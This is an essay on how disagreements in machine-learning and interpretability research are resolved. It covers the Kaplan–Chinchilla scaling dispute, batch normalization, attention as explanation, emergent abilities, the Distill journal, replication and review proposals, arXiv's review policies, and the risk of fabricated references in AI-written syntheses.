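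The number of papers is a poor explanation for disputes within mechanistic interpretability, because the specialty is small enough that its members can know most of the relevant work. The disagreement over permutation networks involved only a few studies, but reconciling them was slow because somebody had to reverse-engineer the networks again. The number of papers probably matters more for researchers outside the specialty, who may cite the first famous paper they find and never hear of the reply.

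### Companies keep some of the evidence

Suppose one company reports that its model refuses 94% of harmful requests, and a rival reports 80%. The first model may be safer, or the second company may have chosen harder requests. To find out, an outsider needs the requests, the rules for deciding what counts as a refusal, and the exact version of each model. Companies often withhold at least one of these.

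*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that the most important claims about AI safety are often the hardest to check. It cites the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which AI developers averaged 40 points out of 100. None of the major developers adequately disclosed how much their test questions overlapped with their training data. Even relatively open companies withhold information. Anthropic published a technical report on Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, and outside bodies tested the model, but the company redacted important parts of its published risk assessment.

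Secrecy explains less of the dispute over sparse autoencoders. Most of the decisive tests used Google's open Gemma models, so anyone with enough computing power could repeat them. Outsiders cannot repeat tests on the features Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet, because the company has not released that model's parameters.

Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS to require authors to list every safety claim about an advanced model and say who can check it. If the evidence for a claim is safe to release, the authors must publish it. If it is too sensitive, they must show it to a confidential panel. If even the panel can't see it, the authors may mention the claim as background but can't use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release. NeurIPS would introduce a checklist in the first year and try out the panel in the second, on at most five papers.

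The rules would not cover the many safety claims that companies make outside conferences, such as those in the Mythos documents, which were company reports. Vishwarupe's team replies that companies want the credibility of peer review and will accept stricter rules to get it. That may be true of some research papers, but a company that can release a model based on its own report has little reason to submit the report to NeurIPS.

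### Do replication projects and new venues help?

Researchers have tried for years to make checking published results more respectable. A challenge to reproduce papers from the ICLR conference began with its 2018 edition and has since become its own conference. NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019, and three other major conferences later adopted it. Vishwarupe and colleagues credit the checklist with making authors more open about code and data. This openness helps when researchers disagree about whether a result is real, but much less when they accept the result and disagree about what it means, as they did after Google DeepMind's harmful-intent test.

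Rerunning someone's code can also reproduce their mistakes. A researcher who rebuilt earlier interpretability experiments from scratch said that doing so made bugs and poor design choices much easier to notice. The researcher suspected that many AI safety papers contain important undiscovered bugs, but said that rebuilding experiments is very slow and often poorly rewarded.

Second Look Research is trying to make such work routine. Lan and colleagues describe its aim as producing open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety research in one place. It ran a fellowship in the summer of 2026 and, according to *Summer AI Safety Opportunities at UChicago XLab*, was also looking for a full-time co-founder. The group found that published code was sometimes incomplete or used different settings from the paper. It expected that repeating a study on a new model would usually cost no more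 than $5,000 once it had working code. It reports that the results of Google's experiments on monitoring a model's written reasoning still hold for GPT-5.5, which is much more capable than the models Google tested. Some experiments are harder to repeat because newer models' training data may include descriptions of them, which could let the models recognise the test.

Money may not be the main obstacle. When someone on a forum proposed a replication group for AI safety, one reader expected to give at least $100,000 and another at least $50,000, provided that competent people ran it. But a third reader had started a company instead of a charity because they expected too little funding for this kind of work. The offers fit Olah and Carter's view that people value such work but the field has few places to make a career of it.

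Schaeffer and colleagues want to create one such place, a conference track for refutations and critiques. Reviewers would judge whether a submission is correct, important and constructive, and researchers whose paper is criticised would take part in the review. The organisers would link each accepted critique to the original paper. The proposal is modelled on the track for datasets and benchmarks that NeurIPS created in 2021 because its organisers thought researchers had too little incentive to work on them.

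Critics might worry that the track would attract petty or hostile submissions, or that some refutations would themselves be wrong. One team, for example, announced that a defence against adversarial attacks did not work, then found errors in its own experiments and had to revise its claims. Schaeffer and colleagues think careful reviewing would reduce both risks, and they suggest a trial of the track.

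Lan and colleagues propose a website where researchers could add replications, failed experiments and criticisms to a published study at any time. Much of this material already exists, but it is scattered across old forum posts, Twitter threads and private messages. Collecting it would save work for anyone trying to understand a dispute. The site would still need volunteers to keep it up to date, and they might get as little credit as the researcher who found the flaw in the optimizer study.

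A track for refutations might also favour papers that prove somebody wrong over papers that, like the third study of the permutation networks, find both sides partly right. The earlier *Machine Learning Retrospectives* workshops, held at two major conferences in 2020, were more open to the second kind. They invited authors to correct their own papers and accepted submissions that pointed out conflicting claims in related work.

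## How did earlier disagreements in machine learning end?

Some earlier disagreements in machine learning ended with a clear answer, and others continued in a different form. Two teams gave conflicting advice on how large to make a language model, and other researchers traced the conflict to differences in how the teams had run their experiments. A control experiment discredited the usual explanation of why batch normalization works. The argument over whether attention weights explain a model's output split into several questions, because people meant different things by "explain". Researchers still dispute whether new abilities appear suddenly as models grow, although they now know that the choice of scoring method can create a sudden jump.

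### How large should a language model be?

With a fixed amount of computing power, a company can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. Training takes roughly

C = 6ND

arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimated that the best N grows in proportion to C^0.73, which leaves C^0.27 for D. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used three methods and got exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 for N. They recommended increasing parameters and text at the same rate.

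Suppose the best model for a team's current compute has 1 billion parameters and trains on 20 billion tokens. The team then gets 100 times more compute.

| Advice | Growth in parameters | Growth in tokens | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 100^0.73, about 29 times | 100^0.27, about 3.5 times | 29 billion parameters, 69 billion tokens |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 100^0.5, or 10 times | 10 times | 10 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens |

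Hoffmann's team at DeepMind tested its advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, but Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. By 2022, developers therefore had good evidence about which advice to follow, but they didn't know why Kaplan's team had reached a different answer.

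Hoffmann's team blamed the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training. Kaplan's team used the same long schedule for every model, so a model whose training stopped early never reached the lower rates and performed worse than it could have.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, checked this explanation by approximating Kaplan's setup and then correcting it in stages. They analysed over 900 training runs, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. On a collection of web text called RefinedWeb, the exponent for N fell as follows:

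| Procedure | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's original | 0.835 |
| Also count the last layer's compute | 0.706 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.602 |
| Also match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.571 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.497 |

(The first exponent is above 0.73 because Kaplan's raw estimate was 0.88. The better-known figure includes a correction for batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update. When Porian and colleagues approximated that correction too, they got 0.717.)

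The last layer of a language model gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Kaplan's team left this layer out when they counted parameters and compute. In Porian's models, that layer made up roughly 10% of the total for the larger ones and 90% for the smallest. Suppose two models have 10 million and 100 million parameters, and the larger one needs 10 times as much text. Compute grows by a factor of 100, so the true exponent relating model size to compute is 0.5. If the count misses 90% of the small model and 10% of the large one, they appear to have 1 million and 90 million parameters. Parameters now seem to grow by a factor of 90 and compute by a factor of 900, so the exponent becomes log 90 / log 900, or about 0.66.

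Warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate gradually rises. Kaplan's team used a warmup of about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which for small models was close to, or more than, all the text they should have trained on. These models needed extra text to get through the warmup, so the best amount of text looked too large at small compute budgets and seemed to grow too slowly as budgets increased. The fixed batch size caused a similar problem because it left small models with only a few hundred updates.

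Hoffmann's team had thought it important to match the learning-rate schedule to each run, but this change moved the exponent only from 0.602 to 0.571. The final setup brought the exponent close to 0.5 without lowering the learning rate at all.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, solved much of the same puzzle almost entirely with algebra. They began with the formula that Hoffmann's team had fitted to its own results:

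L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's loss, E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, and the other constants describe how quickly the loss falls with more parameters and more text. For a fixed C, the loss is lowest when N is proportional to C^(β/(α+β)). The constants that Hoffmann's team published give an exponent of 0.46, and the corrected ones from a re-analysis, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), give 0.51.

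Pearce and Song then rewrote the formula to leave out embedding parameters, which link tokens to the model's internal activations, because Kaplan's team had not counted them. A model may use the same parameters for its embeddings and its last layer, so this is largely the omission that Porian's team found. By Pearce and Song's approximation, a model with 10 million counted parameters has about another 10 million uncounted ones, but in a model with 10 billion counted parameters, only about 1% of the total are uncounted. They simulated 20 models in Kaplan's range of sizes and got an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which constants they used. Hoffmann's results therefore imply an exponent close to Kaplan's 0.73 when researchers study small models and count parameters as Kaplan's team did.

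Pearce and Song regard the parameter count, combined with small models, as the main cause, while Porian's team found that warmup and tuning also mattered. But Porian's team had more to explain, because it started from the raw figure of 0.88, while Pearce and Song were explaining the adjusted figure of 0.73.

Pearce and Song's main result required only information already in the two papers, so somebody could have found it in 2022. Most of the waste had happened by then, because developers had spent two years training models too large for their compute budgets. But scaling studies continued to count parameters in different ways, which made their exponents hard to compare.

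Hoffmann's advice has held up well. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the published sizes of Hoffmann's models differed by up to 15.2% from the sizes a standard formula gives. The best ratio was still about 20 tokens per parameter under every interpretation of the sizes they tried. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, found a bias in one of Hoffmann's three methods. They estimate that using this method at the budget of Meta's largest Llama 3 model would mean training on about 60% too much text and wasting 6.5% of the compute, worth $1.4 million. They also note that developers often train smaller models on far more text than Hoffmann recommended. This makes sense if many people will use the model, because smaller models cost less to run.

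Part of Kaplan's work may come back into use. Hoffmann's formula adds the effects of model size and data, while in Kaplan's each effect depends on the other. *Skaling* (2026) combines Hoffmann's exponents with Kaplan's way of joining the two effects, and the resulting formula predicts losses more accurately than Hoffmann's in most of the paper's own comparisons.

### Why does batch normalization help?

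Batch normalization rescales each activation so that its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1 across a batch of training examples. The network can then stretch and shift the result using two learned numbers. The inventors' explanation, internal covariate shift, assumes that each layer is hard to train while earlier layers keep changing its inputs.

In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar and colleagues tested whether batch normalization helps because it keeps the inputs to each layer stable. They trained one version of a network without batch normalization, one with it, and one with random noise added after each normalization step. The noise's mean and spread changed throughout training, which made the inputs to later layers unstable again. If stable inputs explained the benefit, the noise should have removed most of it, but the noisy version trained almost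 as well as the ordinary normalized one and much better than the network without normalization.

The vagueness that Lipton and Steinhardt criticised still allowed a defender to reply that the noise was the wrong kind of shift. Santurkar's team therefore proposed its own measure, based on how much a layer's gradient (the direction in which training would change its parameters) changes when earlier layers change. By this measure, batch normalization did not reliably reduce the shift.

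They argued that batch normalization makes the loss change more smoothly as the parameters change, so training can take larger steps with less risk of overshooting. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) proves a version of this, in which batch normalization makes the loss less sensitive to the inputs of the normalized layer under certain conditions. The proof makes smoothing a plausible cause of the benefit but doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from it. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) describes a related account for networks whose signals can skip layers, in which batch normalization smooths the loss by making the network rely on its shorter paths early in training.

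Five years after the experiment, *An Empirical Analysis of the Shift and Scale Parameters in BatchNorm* (2023) still introduces internal covariate shift as a known problem and repeats the inventors' suggestion that their method reduces it. In 2026, smoothing is the best-known alternative explanation, though an incomplete one. The question has become less urgent because language models normally use other kinds of normalization.

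### Do attention weights explain a model's output?

The models in this dispute gave each word in a text a weight and used the weighted sum to reach an answer. Researchers often displayed the weights as highlights, as if the brightest words were the reasons for the answer.

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that attention weights often disagreed with gradient-based measures, which estimate how much a small change to each word would affect the output. It also found very different weights that produced equivalent predictions. Suppose a model classifies the review "The acting was brilliant" as positive and puts most of its weight on "brilliant". If it would still classify the review as positive with most of the weight on "The", the weights are a poor explanation of the prediction. The prediction can stay the same because the model mixes information between words before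 it applies the weights, so its activation for "The" may already reflect "brilliant".

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied a few months later that the answer depends on the definition of "explanation", and that a fair test has to consider the whole model. They proposed four tests:

- Give every word the same weight and see whether the model does just as well. If it does, the task doesn't need attention, so it is a bad place to study attention.
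- Train the same model from several random starting points to see how much the weights vary anyway.
- Take the weights from a trained model, freeze them, and see whether they help a simpler model do the task.
- Train an entire model to make the same predictions with different weights, instead of changing the weights of a finished model.

They could still find alternative weights that gave the same predictions, but these did badly in the simpler model, where the original weights were more useful. The original weights therefore contained information about the task that the alternatives lacked. This is compatible with Jain and Wallace's finding, because weights can be informative even if other weights would produce the same answer.

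Akula and Zhu (2022) defined explanation differently in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*. They chose tasks where the attention weights did agree with other measures of importance, and tested how well the explanations increased people's trust in a model and their reliance on it. They concluded that attention cannot be an explanation. This experiment could not settle the earlier argument, because a false explanation can be persuasive and a true one can make people trust a bad model less.

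| What an explanation must do | Do attention weights do it? |
|---|---|
| Agree with other measures of each word's importance | Often not (Jain and Wallace) |
| Be the only weights that give this prediction | No (Jain and Wallace) |
| Contain information that helps another model do the task | In some tasks (Wiegreffe and Pinter) |
| Increase people's trust and reliance | Not well enough (Akula and Zhu) |

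*A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) advises great caution but still finds attention weights useful. They can, for example, help diagnose the problem when a model attends to the wrong part of its input. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) judged that the debate was "unlikely to be resolved soon". The sceptical view remains strong, and in 2026 Lee and colleagues marked attention "no" on all three of their scientific standards. Interpretability researchers still look at attention, but they can now treat the pattern as a clue and use activation patching to test what it does. This lets them keep working without agreeing on what an explanation is.

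### Do abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. The paper concluded that nobody could predict such an ability just by extrapolating from smaller models. Typically, scores stay near chance up to a certain model size, then rise sharply.

In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that the jumps might be a "mirage" created by the choice of score. Suppose an answer is 10 tokens long and a model gets credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

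| Accuracy per token | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |

Accuracy per token rises in equal steps, while the score for whole answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that Schaeffer's team found no emergence under most of the scoring methods in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. The team also produced similar jumps in image networks through the design of their experiments. The survey questions whether this explains everything, because it still finds discontinuities in tasks such as modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock.

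Other critics doubted that the smoother scores measured the right thing. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) discusses the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers. A lower score is better. On a test with four options per question, each correct equally often, a model that always chooses A with complete certainty scores 1.5 on average, while one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. The second score looks like a big improvement, but neither model has learned anything about the questions.

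Du's team proposed plotting a model's abilities against its loss on its training text instead of its size. They found that some abilities appear only once the loss falls below a certain level, even with continuous scores, and they redefined emergence in those terms. This partly answers the mirage argument, but it also changes the question, because under the new definition a small model can gain an emergent ability by training for longer.

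A third account concerns what models gain rather than how fast they gain it. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Lu and colleagues attribute the supposedly new abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning (picking up a task from the prompt). If they are right, a sharp rise on a particular test need not mean that the model has gained a separate skill.

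Some of this disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted the same graphs. A programmer who needs working code gets little from a program with 95% of its tokens right, so a sudden rise in complete solutions matters to her even if accuracy per token improved smoothly. Kaplan's team warned in 2020 that smooth improvements in loss might hide what look like qualitative changes in ability. Someone forecasting what the next model can do needs to know whether a smoother score would have given advance warning. Researchers could test this by publishing forecasts based on small models before anyone trains the larger ones. If the forecasts were usually right, Wei's claim about unpredictability would be wrong, even for abilities that rise steeply.

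The 2025 survey describes the debate as ongoing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents emergent abilities as one of the most interesting results of scaling, but says their suddenness is contested.

### How the endings compare

| Dispute | Type of ending | Time taken | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size and compute | Hidden differences in procedure | 2 years to better advice, 4 to an explanation of the conflict | DeepMind for the advice; Porian's team, and Pearce and Song, for the explanation |
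| Batch normalization | Decisive control against the old explanation, without a complete replacement | 3 years | Researchers who had not invented the method |
| Attention as explanation | Question split by definition, then attention moved on | About 6 months to the main reply; no common answer by 2023 | Critics, then critics of the critics |
| Emergent abilities | Question partly split by definition; still open | About 1 year to the main challenge; unresolved after 4 | Schaeffer's team, then Du's and others |

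How long these disagreements took to end depends on what counts as an ending. In 2022, researchers had a good answer to the question of how large to make a model, but they didn't learn what had gone wrong in Kaplan's experiments until 2024.

The disputes about model size and batch normalization were easier to resolve because both sides agreed on what they wanted to explain. Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams both wanted a lower loss, and nobody doubted that batch normalization helped. In the other two disputes, researchers could accept one another's measurements and still disagree about what counted as an explanation or an ability. The dispute over sparse autoencoders resembles both kinds, since direct comparisons settled how well the autoencoders detect known concepts but not what a "feature" is.

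Much of the decisive work came from people who had not made the original claims. The same was true of the permutation networks, where a third team reconciled the first two. Outsiders like these need the original teams to describe their methods fully. Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams did this well enough for Pearce and Song, but many others don't. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that authors often leave out details needed to reproduce their work. Only 19 of 42 papers had analysis code available.

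A few people may also do much of this checking. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, who challenged emergence, helped write the 2025 check of Hoffmann's results, and Schaeffer led the proposal to create a conference track for refutations.

Four cases can't show how often disputes end in each way or how long they usually last. All four are famous, and people wrote about them partly because they make good stories. A forgotten disagreement would leave few papers to find, so this list probably makes endings look more common than they are. To estimate the rates, someone would have to collect conflicting claims from a random sample of papers and follow each conflict for several years, including those nobody tried to resolve.

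## What can reviews and syntheses do, and who will write them?

A good synthesis can show why two results conflict, but doing so often requires new experiments, and researchers have found few ways to reward the work. Most reviews of mechanistic interpretability teach the subject or survey its methods instead. *Distill*, which published Olah and Carter's essay on research debt, tried to make explanation count as a scientific contribution. Its editors later wrote about why they stopped.

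### What happened to Distill?

*Distill* was a peer-reviewed journal that ran from 2016 to 2021. Its editors complained on its home page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, that researchers often got no credit for interactive diagrams and other unusual work unless they also wrote a conventional paper about it. *Distill* gave them a place to publish this work and offered $10,000 prizes for outstanding explanations.

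Each article had its own repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share and revise code. Reviewers commented there, so readers could follow the arguments behind an article. Readers could also suggest corrections after publication. Some articles linked to notebooks, pages of code that readers could run in a browser. Over 6,000 people opened a notebook, about 3% of those who viewed the articles. Authors sometimes learned from the work too. Gabriel Goh found gaps in his own understanding while building an interactive diagram for his article on momentum, a technique for training networks.

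In an update after the first year, Distill (2018) reported 12 papers and more than a million readers. The editors were volunteers with research jobs, and helping an author could take them 20 to 80 hours per article. Even at 80 hours each, 12 papers come to 960 hours, roughly half of one full-time job for a year. With about 83,000 readers per paper, an article had to save each reader less than four seconds to repay those 80 hours. (This leaves out the authors' own time and any work on articles that the journal rejected.)

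So the explanations were probably worth the effort for the field as a whole, but the work fell on a handful of people. The editors were also short of time for the prize. They received 59 submissions, including whole lecture series, had no good way to judge them, and fell behind schedule.

In July 2021, Distill (2021) announced a hiatus, which has since become indefinite. The editors no longer believed that publishing unusual work in a journal would earn it much credit. In their experience, open-minded institutions took a good article seriously wherever it appeared, and journal publication did not persuade conservative ones. They had also come to think that the main obstacles to such work were the effort and the rare combination of scientific and design skills it required.

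Running a journal made the work harder in other ways. Editors coached authors they might later have to reject. Some gave enough help to deserve co-authorship, but accepting it would have compromised them as judges. Critics saw the editors' own articles as self-promotion, so the team held several back despite thinking readers would value them. More than one volunteer burned out. The editors recommended that most authors publish on their own websites, and worried that a half-hearted *Distill* would discourage others from starting something better.

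This is the editors' own account, and nobody ran a comparable journal with paid staff. With *Distill*, the editors tested whether status would lead to more distillation and concluded that status was not the main thing missing, but they did not test salaries. Judging by the figure of 960 hours, one or two paid editors could have handled the mentoring, though suitable people might have been harder to find than the money. Paying them would not have removed the conflict between coaching authors and judging their work, but a funder could avoid it by employing advisers who have no say in what gets published.

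*Distill* also hosted a community discussion of a much-debated paper. The editors learned from such discussions that reviewers work far harder when they think a paper matters and that others will see their review as a scientific contribution. The editors suggested that reviewers concentrate on important and controversial papers. This is a promising way to resolve disagreements, because explaining two conflicting results more clearly may not reconcile them.

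### Tutorials, surveys and syntheses

A tutorial teaches an idea that specialists already accept, and it succeeds if readers can then use it. A survey of methods sorts what researchers have tried and tells readers where to find it. A synthesis of a disagreement examines a disputed claim and should show readers which side the evidence favours, or what evidence is still missing. One document can do all three, but it can also teach and survey well without clarifying the disagreement.

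Leonard Bereska and Stratis Gavves cite research debt as a motive for their 2024 review of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, which is mainly a survey. Lan and colleagues cite the review for its view that objective evaluation needs well-defined metrics, standard benchmarks and test networks. These would help researchers settle disputes, though a review can't settle any just by calling for them.

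*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) has 29 authors, including members of both teams that had explained the permutation networks differently. Newcomers can learn from a list of open problems what the field doesn't yet know, which they can easily miss in a survey. But the list is meant to identify work that needs doing, so someone facing two conflicting papers may still not learn which to believe.

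The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues comes closer. It has 27 authors and runs to about 130 pages before the references. It is part tutorial, with code notebooks that reproduce key findings, and part survey, with a chart of methods colour-coded to distinguish formally published work from work without peer review. It is most like a synthesis where it compares types of sparse autoencoder or matches tools to purposes. It also proposes a shared framework for evaluating claims, and lists "interpretation vs. truth" as an open problem separate from evaluation and benchmarking. This separation helps readers tell disputes about what a feature is from disputes about whether a method works.

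But a survey this broad could hardly examine every dispute in detail. Porian's team needed a whole paper and hundreds of training runs to explain one conflict about model size. The survey's history of the field covers the argument over attention weights in one sentence, citing both sides. That is reasonable in a history, but it doesn't tell readers what the argument settled.

### How to write a synthesis

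The successful cases suggest a procedure:

1. Fix the claim in words that both sides accept as the thing they disagree about.
2. Collect the results on both sides, including failed attempts and forum posts.
3. Tabulate the model, data, metric and baseline that each study used.
4. Where these differ, run the experiments again, changing one thing at a time.
5. Say what the combined results support and what they leave unexplained.

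Suppose Team A says a probe on a language model's activations can predict when the model will answer a question wrongly, and Team B says it can't. Both teams report probe accuracy on sets of questions where the model gets half the answers wrong. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Experiment | Model | Questions | Probe's accuracy | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | Small | Trivia | 80% | Guessing, 50% |
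| Team B | Large | Arithmetic | 75% | Classifier that sees only the question, 74% |
| Re-run 1 | Small | Trivia | 80% | Same type of classifier, 71% |
| Re-run 2 | Large | Trivia | 79% | Same type of classifier, 70% |
| Re-run 3 | Small | Arithmetic | 74% | Same type of classifier, 73% |

The first two rows differ in model, question type and baseline, so nobody can tell from them why the teams disagree. The first re-run repeats Team A's experiment with the stricter baseline, and the probe's lead falls from 30 points to 9. The probe was partly detecting hard questions, which a classifier can recognise without looking inside the model. The other two re-runs cover the remaining two combinations of model and question type. With both models, the probe leads by 9 points on trivia and 1 point on arithmetic.

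The synthesis can now report that the activations help to predict errors on trivia but add almost nothing on arithmetic, and that model size makes little difference. It can't explain why the two tasks differ. The model may make its arithmetic mistakes while writing out the calculation, after the probe has taken its reading. Someone could test this by taking the reading later. Team A might also insist that beating a guess counts as "predicting" errors, and more experiments would not change that. The author should say so, so that the next researcher knows which part of the argument is worth another experiment.

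Fixing the metric can matter as much as running the experiment again. Lan and colleagues describe an imaginary audit of a medical model that labels descriptions of patients as urgent or non-urgent. The original researchers used activation patching to find the components responsible for the labels. The auditors check the data, rerun part of the study with new random seeds and get similar results. They then notice that the study measured only the probability of the word "urgent". When they compare the logits for the two labels instead, several components that seemed important have no effect or the opposite effect. As in the earlier Eiffel Tower example, the result depends on the metric, so an exact replication would have repeated the original mistake.

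### A proposal for continuous reviewing

A published synthesis starts to go out of date as soon as someone runs another experiment. Lan and colleagues want a review that researchers can keep revising, and their proposal has three parts.

The first is the platform where researchers would post replications, criticisms and partial results. Each set of experiments would have its own repository, which anyone could copy and continue from where the original team stopped. The proposal gives an example of a result that such a site might keep from being overlooked. Someone reanalysed the well-known circuit for choosing the right name in a sentence, using a different test, and recovered only a fraction of the original effect. The result appeared in a comment on a forum post, with a remark about the "uncertainty in interpreting these numbers". Later researchers may have resolved that uncertainty, but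 a reader of the original paper would not know where to look.

The second part is a set of guidelines that users would draft, support with evidence and revise. One guideline might be that anyone who claims to have found a circuit should run a particular test. If another study found a flaw in the test, users would add the objection and reconsider the guideline. Lan and colleagues point to precedents in other fields. Biology's MIAME standard lists what a study must report about a microarray experiment so that others can interpret and repeat it. A similar standard for interpretability would make the third step of a synthesis much easier, because every paper would state its model, data, metric and baseline.

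The third part would trace each claim back to the specific plots, experiments and assumptions behind it, whereas an ordinary citation points to an entire paper. If an assumption turned out to be false, the system would mark every claim that relied on it as doubtful and alert the people following those claims. AI agents could trace the long chains of claims, and people would check the agents' work. Tracing claims this way would address the research debt that builds up when a tool relies on a disputed result, such as the label on an attention head. Researchers who disagreed about what a claim depends on could each keep their own version of the map.

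Lan and colleagues answer several objections to standards. Some people think practical success is enough, so a method that steers a model well needs no further rules. Lan and colleagues reply that somebody still has to define "well", and that a benchmark may leave out cases that matter in use. They address the worry that standards would stifle new ideas by saying that guidelines should be minimal and that users should remove arbitrary ones. Others doubt that anyone can define good practice precisely. The proposal would have researchers report more uncertainty when they can't run a recommended test, rather than impose exact thresholds. Even if it is too early for standards, Lan and colleagues argue, the field can start drafting them and find out where people disagree.

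The last objection is that techniques change too fast. Lan and colleagues expect broad approaches such as activation patching and steering to last, much as good programming habits outlive particular software. That seems right for patching but less convincing for detailed advice about tools like sparse autoencoders, whose recommended uses narrowed within about two years.

Finding people to do the work is a more serious difficulty. Researchers would build public portfolios of reviews and replications, as programmers do on GitHub and Stack Overflow, in the hope that employers would come to value them. *Distill* also relied on recognition to motivate contributors, and that didn't work. But reviewing one plot takes much less time than producing a *Distill* article, so each volunteer could do less work.

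Lan and colleagues' 2026 paper presents a design for the platform, with worked examples. They had not yet gathered any users and planned to test the idea later, perhaps with surveys and workshops. Related projects include ARBOR, started by David Bau's laboratory, where researchers post questions about reasoning models, share partial results and look for collaborators. ARBOR does not focus on checking published studies, and the new platform would fill that gap.

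### arXiv's limits on reviews

Most machine-learning researchers post their papers on arXiv, a free repository, before peer review. In October 2025, arXiv's computer-science section began taking review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them (*Attention Authors*, 2025). arXiv said that it had been "flooded with papers", and that language models had made papers without new results especially quick to write. According to 404 Media, arXiv described the change more as stricter enforcement of old rules than as a new policy. The change did not affect ordinary research papers. The Decoder reported that other fields might adopt the same practice if they developed the same problem.

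Submissions to arXiv have continued to rise, reaching 40,363 in September 2026, up from 20,569 two years earlier, according to Boboris (2026) in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. That month's submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets. The Insider reports that submissions to the artificial intelligence section rose more than sixfold over the same two years.

arXiv has therefore added restrictions that apply to every kind of paper. Since May 2026, authors have risked a one-year suspension if they leave clear signs of unchecked AI output in a paper, such as references to works that don't exist. After the suspension, they need peer-reviewed acceptance before they can post anything, as ETV Bharat (2026) explains. Since 1 October 2026, each author has also been limited to two new submissions a month, which arXiv calls a stopgap.

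The monthly limit will hardly affect someone who spends half a year on a synthesis. The 2025 rule could delay the synthesis until after peer review, because without new experiments it looks like a review article, and people may need it most during those months. A reasonable argument for the delay is that many people read a synthesis instead of the original studies, so its mistakes can spread further.

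A synthesis that reruns the disputed experiments contains new results, so arXiv's moderators would probably treat it as ordinary research. The rule may therefore encourage authors to write this more useful kind of synthesis, although it favours those with the time and computing power to do so.

For a smaller contribution, *Policies for specific content types* describes "comments-on" papers, which don't have to stand alone as complete research. The original authors may post a reply, and both sides then continue by revising their first papers instead of adding new ones. This format suits an objection to a single study better than a comparison of a dozen. With rare exceptions, the original work must also be on arXiv, which rules out comments on much of the interpretability research that appears only on blogs and forums. Authors can still publish elsewhere, such as in the Stanford Digital Repository,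 which invites the university's computer scientists to post their reviews.

### Can AI write the syntheses?

AI systems could take over much of the tedious work in a synthesis, such as finding studies, filling in the table and rerunning published code. But they could get the literature wrong. An analysis described by The Next Web found at least one fabricated reference in about one in 2,828 papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Earlier studies estimated that language models invented between 30% and 69% of the references they produced on biomedical topics.

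These figures give only a rough idea of how accurate an AI-written synthesis would be. The analysis counted all papers, whether people or AI wrote them, and the earlier studies may not apply to newer systems that can look up their sources. Invented references are also among the easiest errors to catch, since anyone can check whether a paper exists. It is much harder to notice that a real paper doesn't support the sentence that cites it. People make this mistake too, as Jørgensen and Hansen did when they described how AxBench chose its steering strengths. An automatic check for fabricated references would have missed their error, and a synthesis depends on getting such details right.

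Celik and Al-Hashimi use "verification debt" to mean the checking that remains before anyone can rely on a result. They argue that it arises because AI systems produce material faster than experts can evaluate it, and because the material may demand more knowledge or attention than the available person has. One sentence from a model can take days to check if it introduces an important assumption, whereas a long summary of familiar work might take an hour.

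If an AI-written synthesis makes 200 statements about other papers, and each takes 10 minutes to check against its source, one person could check them all in about 33 hours. If nobody does, and 100 readers each check the 20 statements that matter to them, they spend about 333 hours in total. The next 100 readers will have to repeat the work unless someone publishes the results. By producing a readable summary in minutes, the AI system reduces the research debt that comes from missing summaries, but it may add debt in the form of unchecked statements.

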